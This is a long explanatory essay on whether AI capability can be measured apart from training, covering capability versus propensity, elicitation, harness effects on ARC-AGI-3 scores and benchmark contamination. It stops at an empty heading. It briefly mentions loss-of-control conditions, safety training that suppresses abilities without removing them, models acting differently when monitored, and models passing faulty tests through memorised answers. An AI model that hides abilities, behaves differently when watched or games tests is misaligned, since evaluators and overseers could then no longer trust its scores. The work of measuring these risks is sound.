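# Whether AI capability can be measured independently of training, and what this means for safety evaluations

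## What do evaluators mean by a capability, and what would independence from training mean?

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, such as whether a language model can find a flaw in a piece of software or troubleshoot a failed laboratory procedure. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers run these tests, and developers use the results when deciding how to release a system and with what safeguards. Evaluators usually treat capability as a property of the system, as top speed is a property of a car. But a language model gets all its abilities from training, and developers train their models on different material and for different purposes. A high score may therefore reflect general ability, training that closely resembled the test, or both.

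### How developers train and test a language model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the stage that takes the most computing power, the developer feeds the model a huge amount of text and other data. A language model has to predict the next piece of text, and when it predicts badly, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numerical strengths of the connections inside its network. The resulting base model has absorbed a lot of information but only continues whatever text it receives. Given an exam question, it may write an answer or more exam questions.

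Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples or tasks. Developers use it to turn a base model into one that answers requests (instruction training), to make a model decline harmful requests (refusal training), or to improve it at a particular job. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own outputs, and a reward makes some kinds more likely and others less. The reward can come from human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. Bengio and colleagues note that recent capability gains have come increasingly from these later stages, so pretraining alone does not determine what a model can do.

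Two features of training matter for measurement. The training distribution is the mix of data and tasks that a developer trained the model on, including how often each kind appeared. The training signal is the objective or reward that determines which outputs training makes more likely. Together they set a model's preparation for a given test, which is how closely its training resembled the task.

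Most tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Direct evaluation means running a benchmark on a model with no further training. Safety evaluators often go further, because a criminal or a determined user might get more out of the model than a plain question would. They use elicitation, which is prompting, tools or further training that brings out the model's best performance. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes how such an evaluation works. The evaluator picks a measure of risk, such as the number of hidden vulnerabilities a model plants in company code each month, and builds a substitute task that resembles the dangerous one. The evaluator then elicits the model's strongest performance on the substitute and extrapolates from it to an upper limit on the risk.

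### Capability and propensity

Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently it can perform them, "in specific conditions". People often leave out the conditions when they report a score. Researchers do not agree on what "capabilities" means or how to measure them, according to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024). The same paper explains that safety work needs more than raw test results, because an account of risk must cover what a system can do in general, and a test shows only what it did in the situations someone thought to try. A capability, then, is what a system can do under stated conditions, rather than what it did on one test.

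A propensity is what a system tends to do when it could act in more than one way. For example, a model that can write a convincing lie may almost never write one. Redwood Research admits it has no precise way to distinguish a propensity from a capability. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, distinguish the two by what makes behaviour vary, which is difficulty for capabilities and incentives for propensities.

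Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, offer a mathematical criterion. For a capability, they take a standard formula from educational testing:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply the chance of success changes around that difficulty. When ability equals difficulty the chance of success is one half, and more ability always raises it. For a propensity they multiply a rising curve by a falling one, so that success is likely only within a band. If the upper edge of the band goes to infinity, the formula becomes the one for capability. One of their test items offers a choice between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars, and a 1% chance of 500 dollars, which pay 10, 15 and 5 dollars on average. An overcautious system takes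 the certain 10, a reckless one gambles on the 500, and only a system with moderate risk aversion picks the 50% chance of 30, which is the best option.

On this account, a capability is a trait that a system cannot have too much of. The criterion is useful, but the result depends on the scoring rule. For example, being too willing to answer when unsure lowers the score on a test that deducts marks for wrong answers, so this willingness counts as a propensity. If the test has no such deduction, more of it never lowers the score, and the same trait passes for a capability.

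### Competence and performance

In linguistics, Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) addressed a version of this problem by distinguishing competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language in concrete situations. Because real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, Chomsky's theory describes an ideal speaker-listener, unaffected by memory limits, distraction and error. Linguists have to use speakers' imperfect performance to infer the rules those speakers have mastered.

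Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines, drawing on developmental psychology. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that objects fall. Yet they stare longer at an unsupported object than at one resting on a surface, as if surprised. They had the knowledge but lacked the motor control to show it. Removing an obstacle can also confirm an inability. Researchers who suspected that chimpanzees couldn't speak only because they had the wrong vocal tract taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, which made a real lack of competence more credible. In elicitation, evaluators likewise remove whatever might be hiding an ability, then test again.

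Because people object to saying that a machine has "knowledge", Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. A student can pass a test by cheating or fail it by panicking, so performance is not conclusive evidence of competence. They cite an experiment by Hu and Frank on whether models track grammatical agreement. Asking a model which is better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", often gave worse results than comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the two strings, because the explicit question added a demand of its own. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests that, if language models have any competence, it is most naturally located in the probabilities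 they assign to strings, while prompted answers are performance.

The analogy is imperfect because the "ideal conditions" for a language model may include fine-tuning, which changes the weights. Ignoring a speaker's fatigue and poor memory leaves the speaker's grammar unchanged, but a linguist who first gave the speaker grammar lessons would no longer be measuring the speaker's original competence.

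### The two-axis picture

Safety researchers commonly think of capability and alignment as two axes of a graph, one for what a model can do and the other for how well its propensities fit what people intend. Bengio and colleagues use a version of this picture in their account of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. They list three separate conditions for it: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity, and a deployment environment that gives the system an opportunity. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise treats assessing dangerous capabilities and assessing a system's propensity to use them as separate tasks, while conceding that the science of both is young. *PropensityBench* (2025) makes the boldest claim, calling propensity "a distinct and orthogonal axis of evaluation" because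 its own safety scores correlate only weakly with a general ranking of models.

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) also distinguishes between two methods of evaluation. Evaluators can study either capability or propensity by examining a model's internal workings or its behaviour. Most scores that reach decision-makers are based on behaviour, and a single behaviour, such as a wrong answer, can result from either the model's capability or its propensity.

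Several decisions assume that capability can be measured on its own. Many developers' safety frameworks require stricter safeguards once a model reaches a set level of dangerous capability, called a capability threshold. Capability tests also inform release decisions. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If a test instead puts a low enough upper limit on what a model can do, the developer can argue that the model is safe without knowing anything about its inclinations. Separating capability from propensity also affects which version of a model evaluators test. Those who count refusals as propensity will want to measure capability on a version that does not refuse.

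All of this assumes that a developer can change a model on one axis without changing its measurement on the other. Suppose a model's score on a hacking benchmark falls by half after safety training. The model may have lost the skill, or it may have kept the skill and stopped using it. A developer worried about stolen weights needs to know which, but can't tell from the score alone.

### Three claims about training

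Arguments over whether capability is "independent of training" tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

Nobody disputes the causal claim that training produces abilities. What developers teach a model in pretraining can have lasting effects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews work on models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) that had safety built into pretraining and still resisted malicious fine-tuning after 10,000 steps on biothreat-related data. But the causal claim implies very little about measurement. A weightlifter's strength comes largely from exercise, and we can still measure it with a barbell.

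The comparative claim is that when developers have trained two models differently, the gap between their scores partly reflects preparation. Unequal preparation can mislead, as in a study Millière and Rathkopf recount, in which people beat language models at matching subjects to verbs across nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen added a few worked examples to the prompts, the models did as well as the people or better. Someone who accepts the comparative claim can still believe in an underlying ability and try to measure it by giving every model the same preparation. Experiments are needed to determine how large the effect of preparation is and what remains after such a correction.

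The definitional claim goes further, holding that no capability score exists until someone has specified the tasks and the permitted adaptation. A score is S(M, T, A), where M is the model, T is the set of tasks with their scoring rule, and A is whatever the evaluator may do to help, including prompts, tools, computing time and further training. On this view, S(M) alone is incomplete, like a runner's best time without a distance. Computing time shows why A is needed. Millière and Rathkopf point to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering and can go from failing a problem to solving it, with the same weights, when the evaluator allows a longer chain of steps.

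Independence from training would mean something different under each claim. Under the comparative claim, a measurement is independent to the extent that differences in preparation do not change it. The definitional claim rules out a score that depends on no conditions, but it allows a weaker and more useful kind of independence, in which models keep nearly the same order across many reasonable choices of T and A. If the order is that stable, evaluators may speak of "more capable" models without stating the conditions each time, much as people call one athlete fitter than another.

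### One model, four scores

An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference. An evaluator tests four versions of a model, all derived from the same pretrained weights, on 200 multiple-choice questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Each question has four options, so guessing would get about 50 right. A refusal or an unreadable reply counts as wrong.

| Version tested | Further training | Correct out of 200 | Score |
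|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text predictor | None | 62 | 31% |
| Instruction-trained | General practice at answering requests | 116 | 58% |
| Refusal-trained | The instruction-trained version, then practice at declining hazardous requests | 44 | 22% |
| Task-specific | The instruction-trained version, then 5,000 similar questions with answers | 162 | 81% |

The raw predictor's 31% is the easiest score to challenge, because the model often continues the list of questions instead of choosing an option. If the evaluator checks which of the four options the model rates as most probable, the same weights get 110 questions right, or 55%. Real models also behave this way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a base model that could not reply in the format required by a test of reasoning about false beliefs, though it may have shown the relevant competence in its probabilities. If it did, instruction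 training mostly made an existing ability usable. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) found something similar for grammar and word meaning, where instruction training improved performance but left the study's measure of competence largely unchanged. Whether the same holds for laboratory troubleshooting remains open.

The refusal-trained version scores 22%, which is below chance. It declined 124 of the 200 questions and got 44 of the other 76 right. That is 58% of the questions it attempted, the same rate as before refusal training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes research by Jain and colleagues in which safety fine-tuning often acted as a "wrapper" that suppressed abilities without removing them, and the invented figures here fit that pattern. The 22% score is still a fair estimate of how often an ordinary user who asks these questions plainly will get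 a correct answer.

The 81% score doesn't show whether fine-tuning on the extra 5,000 questions brought out knowledge the model already had or taught it something new. The distinction may hardly matter to a developer about to publish the weights, since anyone with the data could repeat the fine-tuning, but it matters a great deal for a claim about what the model could do beforehand. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) puts building capability, specialising in a task, extending capability and safety training into separate categories, which would help an evaluator record what happened to each version. However, the categories describe the developer's aims, and a model can gain new knowledge from a stage meant only as specialisation.

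Which score to use as the measure of capability depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An evaluator interested in ordinary use of the released product should report 22%. One worried about a user who gets around the refusals should start from 58%, and one worried about an adversary with the weights and suitable data should start from 81%. The causal claim is true of every row, so it does not help to choose between them. The definitional claim explains why no single score is the capability, since the rows differ in the adaptation that the evaluator allowed.

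Testing the comparative claim requires a second model. Suppose a rival scores 66% after instruction training, ahead of the first model's 58%, because its developer happened to include many laboratory questions in the training data. The evaluator then fine-tunes both models on the same 5,000 questions, and the rival rises only to 76%, behind the first model's 81%, which shows that its early lead came from preparation. If the rival had stayed ahead after the shared fine-tuning, and on other sets of laboratory questions too, preparation would be a much weaker explanation of its lead, and the evaluator would have good reason to call the rival more capable at this kind of work.

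## Can a capability be defined without choosing a set of tasks?

Averaging performance over every possible task cannot show that one learning system is better than another, so an evaluator cannot use it to avoid choosing a set of tasks. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, proved in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), shows that any two learning algorithms do equally well on average if every possible rule connecting questions to answers gets equal weight.

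Suppose mushrooms vary in only three ways: the cap is red or brown, the cap is spotted or plain, and the stem has a ring or doesn't. That makes eight kinds, each either poisonous or edible. A learner sees the correct label for five kinds and has to guess the other three. There are 2³ = 8 ways to label those three. Whatever the learner guesses, one of the eight agrees with all three guesses, three agree with two, three with one, and one with none, so the average is 1.5 correct out of 3. A learner that follows a pattern it finds in the five labels therefore does no better on average than one that finds the same pattern and guesses the opposite.

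The proof assumes that only unseen cases count towards the score, that all mistakes count equally, and that the choice of examples does not depend on the remaining answers. These assumptions are fairly mild. The proof also gives every rule the same weight, which is much less realistic because, when there are many possible cases, almost all rules have no pattern. Suppose a single feature determines which mushrooms are poisonous. Only six rules remain, and any two of them agree on at most four of the eight kinds, so five labelled examples always identify the right one. The learner that looks for a pattern now gets all 3 unseen kinds right, and the contrary one gets 0.

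The theorem implies that anyone who calls one learner better than another in general is assuming something about which tasks are likely. It does not imply that all language models are equally capable, because the world that people write about has a lot of structure.

### Weighting tasks by simplicity

Legg and Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), looked for a definition of intelligence that would apply to any kind of system. Their assumption is that simple environments should count for more than complicated ones. An environment here is anything that takes in an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, work with a version of the score that comes to this:

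Υ(A) = Σ 2^(−K(e)) × V(A, e)

The sum runs over roughly every environment e that a computer could simulate. V(A, e) is agent A's average reward in e, on a scale from 0 to 1, with later rewards counting for less. K(e) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces e. An environment that takes 10 bits gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits gets about one in a million. The weights fall so quickly that environments of 100 bits or fewer determine almost the whole score, even though almost all environments are more complex, as *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects.

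A more serious difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Mathematicians fix the language by choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. This choice has a limited effect on measures of a text's complexity, because switching machines changes the result by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter proved that intelligence scores have no comparable guarantee.

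Their argument uses AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine. They construct an environment that never rewards an agent whose first action is the same as AIXI's and always gives full reward to any other agent. They give this environment 99.9% of the weight and divide the remaining 0.1% among all environments in their original proportions. Every environment still has some weight, so the new measure satisfies the formal definition, but AIXI now scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. By a related construction, any behaviour that a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine.

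Nobody would choose such a machine in practice, and Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind their worst cases are unnatural, but there is no accepted definition of a natural one. They describe Müller's attempt to identify natural machines by how briefly they can simulate one another, which failed because the calculation has no stable solution. If we instead require a short translation from a trusted machine, we still have to decide which machine to trust. The proof shows that the formula produces no ranking until someone has chosen a machine, but it doesn't show that sensible reference machines would disagree about today's models.

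Leike and Hutter's results are also relevant to training. AIXI gets the highest score only if its prior (its built-in expectations about which environments are likely) uses the same reference machine as the test. With a badly chosen prior, its score can fall almost to the minimum. This is an idealised case of preparation, since the best-scoring agent is the one whose expectations match the test's weights. An agent can also score well by storing AIXI's early moves in a lookup table, so even a test that covers every environment can't distinguish skill from memorised answers.

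### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) tries to deal with memorised skill directly. A developer can get a high score on almost any single task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or practice, so Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Without its averaging over tasks and courses of training, his formula has roughly this shape:

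efficiency = (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Prior knowledge is the relevant information a system starts with, and experience is what it picks up while learning. Generalising is harder when the practice material reveals less of what the test requires. If two systems start with the same knowledge and both reach 80% on a new kind of puzzle, one after 10 examples and the other after 10,000, the first is far more intelligent by this measure. Chollet still had to choose tasks, because his measure is an average over a stated range of them. He recommended tests that need only knowledge people have from early childhood, such as counting and the fact that objects persist.

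Nobody outside the developer can calculate the denominator for a language model without knowing how much relevant material it was trained on. Developers seldom publish their training data in enough detail to show this.

Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks approximate the idea with puzzles designed to be new to whoever attempts them. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the goal and the rules. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a September 2026 report by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, the scoring compares the number of actions a player needs with the median for people who completed the level. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels.

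That is strong evidence of efficient learning within the games. But an action count leaves out everything the model learned before it started playing. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that four leading developers published ARC-AGI results in their model documentation in 2025, and a benchmark this prominent gives developers a reason to train on similar puzzles. If one of them did, its model might need fewer actions, and outsiders could not tell how much of the improvement came from that training.

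### Capabilities as dispositions

Voudouris and colleagues take a different approach and treat capabilities as dispositions, which are facts about what something would do under particular conditions. A wine glass is fragile even while it sits safely on a shelf, because it would break if something hit it hard enough. They write a disposition as a conditional probability:

p(v | π, θ)

Here v is the behaviour of interest, π is the set of features of the situation that affect it, and θ is the set of properties of the system. To measure the disposition, an evaluator keeps the system fixed, varies π, and records how often v happens. For a capability such as arithmetic, π would contain demands like the number of steps, the length of the numbers, and the amount of carrying. For a propensity such as giving forbidden advice, it would contain incentives, such as whether the user offers a moral justification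 or whether anyone seems to be monitoring the conversation.

The result is a curve. A model might solve 95% of four-step problems, 60% of eight-step problems and 5% of sixteen-step problems. It would score 53% on a test with equal numbers of each and much higher on a test of mostly four-step problems, but the curve would be the same. Voudouris and colleagues compare an average benchmark score to measuring the temperature of tea with eight improvised indicators, including a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. If five of them react, the temperature is recorded as 62.5%. This number tends to rise as the tea gets hotter, but it also depends on which objects were available.

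Evaluators may also be able to use a curve to extrapolate from harmless substitute tasks to dangerous ones, much as engineers infer a material's strength from its behaviour under moderate loads. This only works if the evaluator has identified the right demands, and Voudouris and colleagues concede that nobody yet has a mature theory of what makes a task hard for a language model. They insist that evaluators must define demands before testing and without looking at which systems fail, and they criticise the common use of item response theory in AI evaluation on the same grounds.

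So the evaluator still has to choose, but chooses features instead of test questions, as a benchmark designer would. Choosing features is better because it involves a claim that can turn out to be wrong, which a list of questions does not. For example, if longer numbers don't lower the model's success rate, the hypothesis about number length is wrong.

### Which system got the score?

Voudouris and colleagues want the evaluator to first specify which system is being tested. "The model" might mean the bare network, the network with its instructions and safety filters, or a complete product with search and other tools. A fragile glass in a padded box is still fragile, but dropping the box tests the glass and the padding together.

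GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate the problem. ARC Prize tested the model with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used features that OpenAI had designed for Astra to preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

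| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings as well as different harnesses. At maximum effort, changing only the harness makes a difference of about 36 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra leads 62.7% to 7.8%, a gap of 55 points rather than 92.

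OpenAI questioned the Standard harness in July, before Astra's release. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the company trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. When OpenAI turned on the two settings that matched this training, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize responded that a standard approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

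OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but its argument still matters because identical software can suit one model's training better than another's. Testing both models under the same conditions then doesn't make them equally prepared. ARC Prize has said it will report both results and label each with its harness. Readers can then see which system got which score, though they still have to decide which score answers their question.

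### Success when the model "tries"

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) identify a language model with its architecture and weights. They count prompts, sampling methods and surrounding software as background conditions. On this view, Astra's two scores belong to one model under two sets of conditions.

Their proposal adapts an old idea from philosophy, that someone can do a thing if they would succeed on trying. A model has an ability if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries", though they don't claim that models have intentions. A model counts as trying to add two numbers if addition is the best explanation of its output, and the evaluator can check this by changing the question. If the model is adding 23 and 34, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but replacing the plus sign with the word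 "plus" should not. Suppose the prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever the question. The model gives the correct sum of 23 and 34, but it still outputs 57 when 23 becomes 24, so its first answer was not evidence that it can add.

The evaluator discards responses that fail this check and calculates the success rate on the rest. For the refusal-trained model in the invented laboratory example, that rate would be 58%, its score on the questions it attempted. Voudouris and colleagues would keep the refusals as data about a propensity and study how they vary with incentives. Discarding them is simpler but becomes risky when few responses remain. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions from a narrow range of attempts, and a model that tries only the easy questions would look more capable than it is.

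Their definition requires only that suitable conditions exist, so the 99.9% result supports the claim that Astra can learn games of this kind, and the 62.7% result does not refute it. That suits an evaluator worried about misuse, since attackers can write their own software. The definition is less helpful for ranking models that have to work under the same constraints. Under this definition, a fine-tuned copy is also a different model because its weights have changed, so a separate measure is needed for what the original could do with more training.

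Harding and Sharadin's account also depends on tasks, because the evaluator must decide which questions represent the ability and what counts as success. In their example, someone who can spot forged Yuan dynasty vases may or may not be able to spot forged Ming vases, depending on how similar the two are. More recent technical definitions make this dependence explicit. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) says a capability is present when average performance over a stated distribution of questions and prompts stays clearly above a baseline. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a consistent pattern of behaviour across groups of similar test items.

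### When two models swap places

How much does the choice of tasks matter when comparing models? Suppose model A scores 90% on questions in familiar formats and 50% on questions in unfamiliar ones, while model B scores 70% on both. If f is the share of the test in familiar formats, their overall scores are:

A = 90f + 50(1 − f) = 50 + 40f

B = 70f + 70(1 − f) = 70

A leads only when f is greater than one half. A beats B by 82% to 70% on a test with 80% familiar formats but loses by 70% to 58% on a test with 20%, even though both tests are accurate and neither model has changed.

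The order can flip only because each model is better at something. If B had scored 45% on unfamiliar formats, A would win on every possible mix, and an evaluator could call A better without choosing a value for f. This kind of ranking is attractive because it needs no weights, but it still needs a limited range of tasks. Leike and Hutter proved that, across all the environments in their theory, no agent does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere, because for any agent, however poor, some environment rewards its particular choices and penalizes the alternatives.

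Reporting A's 90% and 50% separately, as Voudouris and colleagues would prefer, removes the puzzle about which model is ahead. But familiarity is harder to measure than the number of digits in an arithmetic problem, because it depends on what a particular model saw in training. The same question may be familiar to A and new to B, so an evaluator who wants to label the questions before testing needs the training records that Chollet's formula also requires.

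### Can a relative measure be objective?

Capability can be objective even though it depends on the choice of tasks, just as water's boiling point is objective even though it falls from 100°C at sea level to about 93°C at an altitude of 2,000 metres. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) take a similar view of AI in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*. They define a capability as a summary of how a model responds across a chosen family of tasks, and call it an intrinsic property of the model with respect to that family. Once evaluators have agreed on the tasks and conditions, there is a right answer, and it doesn't depend on which model they prefer.

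Wu and colleagues show that random sampling can estimate a model's average performance even if the evaluator knows nothing about its internals. If the model will operate in many unrelated settings, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of settings and to the inverse square of the permitted error. Ignoring constants, an error of 5 percentage points requires roughly 1/0.05² = 400 samples per setting, or 40,000 for a hundred settings. Claims without exceptions, such as that a model never makes a mistake in addition, are much harder to verify. A model could make all its mistakes on a handful of problems that nobody tried, and Wu and colleagues prove that for some broad classes of model no feasible number of outside tests can rule this out.

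The comparison with boiling points is also imperfect, because AI evaluators have no law for calculating how a score will change with test conditions. Chemists know how boiling points change with pressure, so they can measure at one pressure and calculate the result at another. In ARC Prize's results, switching to the Provider Adapter harness added 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort, so no fixed correction converts scores from one harness to the other, even for one model on one benchmark.

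A capability score can be objective and still give an evaluator little information about how a model will perform in the situation that matters. Evaluators should therefore choose test conditions that resemble that situation. For example, a hospital choosing between two models for its records system should test both in that system, even if one has a much better score elsewhere.

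## How much of a benchmark score comes from training that resembled the test?

Evaluators who agree on the tasks, the software and the scoring rule can still disagree about what a score means, because training may have prepared one model for the test better than another. Suppose a model correctly answers a word problem about the price of 12 pencils. The training data may have contained that problem and its answer, which researchers call leakage or contamination. Or the developer may have trained the model on thousands of other school word problems in the same format. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this training on the test task. Or the developer may have done nothing special, and the model may have had plenty of practice from the shopping arithmetic on ordinary web pages.

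Leakage is an error that a developer can fix by deleting the question. Training on the test task is legitimate and often good for users, but it makes comparisons with less practised models misleading. Similarity between everyday text and a test's content affects every language model, and nobody can remove it.

### Leaked questions and answers

SWE-bench Verified was until recently one of the most widely used tests of programming ability. It has 500 tasks, each taken from a problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. OpenAI's February 2026 audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, gives two reasons why the company has stopped reporting scores on it. Many of the tests are faulty, which mostly lowers scores, and some of the tasks and solutions were in models' training data, which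 raises them.

To find faulty tests, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests accepted only a particular implementation and so rejected correct fixes. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the task description never mentioned. One test imported a function called get_annotation, a name missing from the description, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. The 82 tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible, a perfect programmer with no inside information would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

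OpenAI tested for prior exposure by having GPT-5 question three other models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) over 15 turns. For some tasks, each model reproduced the official fix or exact details from the task description. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. A model that can recite a fix must have been trained on it, but it might have solved the task without that exposure.

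The stronger evidence comes from 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. One required a parameter named edit_only, which the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django, the project in question, had added this parameter around version 4.1. Here exposure helped the model pass a faulty test, so the two problems can partly cancel out in the final score. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, but this is only a rough guide to the effect of exposure, since some of the solutions may have been good guesses and OpenAI did not estimate how many points exposure adds.

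OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation, this time because of faulty tasks rather than exposure. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That is higher than the roughly 70% of tasks that OpenAI considers sound, so models must have passed some of the broken ones. Some tests were too lenient and accepted incomplete fixes.

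Developers usually look for leakage by searching the training data for long strings of text from the test, which misses paraphrases. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for "semantic duplicates", which are items that differ in wording from a test question but teach the model how to solve it. For example, one question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a function that does the same job with different variable names. Every MBPP exercise had at least one such duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of the duplicates. One of Olmo's training sets also contained at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic puzzle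 benchmark word for word, a problem the Olmo team has since fixed.

Spiesberger and colleagues then measured how much duplicates help. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, and accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. When duplicates made up only about 4 in 10,000 training items, their estimate of the rate in real training data, the model still gained 10 to 11 points on questions it had not seen in any form. The search found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo's actual training data, so these gains show only what contamination could do to a MuSR score. Olmo may also have gained partly by imitating a stronger model's reasoning, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked answers used for fine-tuning.

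Some developers now check for paraphrases too. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, or about 5 million pairs, by exact wording, near-duplication and meaning. But such a check can only remove training items that match a test question. In the MuSR experiment, the model improved just as much on questions with no match, which suggests it had learned something about the whole kind of task.

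### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the effect of training that resembled the test in 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They used MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GSM8K, which has multi-step school mathematics problems. These two benchmarks dominated from 2022 to 2024.

"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" divides models into those from before November 2023 and those from after it. Around that time, developers' technical reports began to mention practices that amount to training on the test task. Some developers included question-and-answer data in pretraining, and others chose the mix of training text that did best on benchmarks.

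Newer models often used more computing power, so the comparison had to allow for that. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads. Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and read 2 trillion tokens, which gives about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Llama 3 8B is almost nine times smaller but read 15 trillion tokens, for about 7.2 × 10²³. On this measure the two are near equals, and their scores were in fact close. The full comparison fits this equation to all the models:

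A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is accuracy and C is training compute. Below a certain amount of compute, given by c, a model scores r, which is no better than guessing. Above it, accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, at a rate set by α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and ε is random noise. The important number is θ, the average advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same compute.

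In direct evaluation, θ, the lead of newer models over older ones, was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data and tested it again, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The gap shrank to 0.5 points on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from zero, with the older models slightly ahead on MMLU. Most of the change came from older models, many of which had scored near chance before fine-tuning and gained tens of points, while newer models improved much less.

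If training that resembled the test caused the newer models' lead, then giving that training to copies of older models should produce a similar lead over untouched copies. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of each older model on the same material and left another copy alone. The fine-tuned copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. When both sets of copies then received further fine-tuning, the gap fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

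### The format of the question

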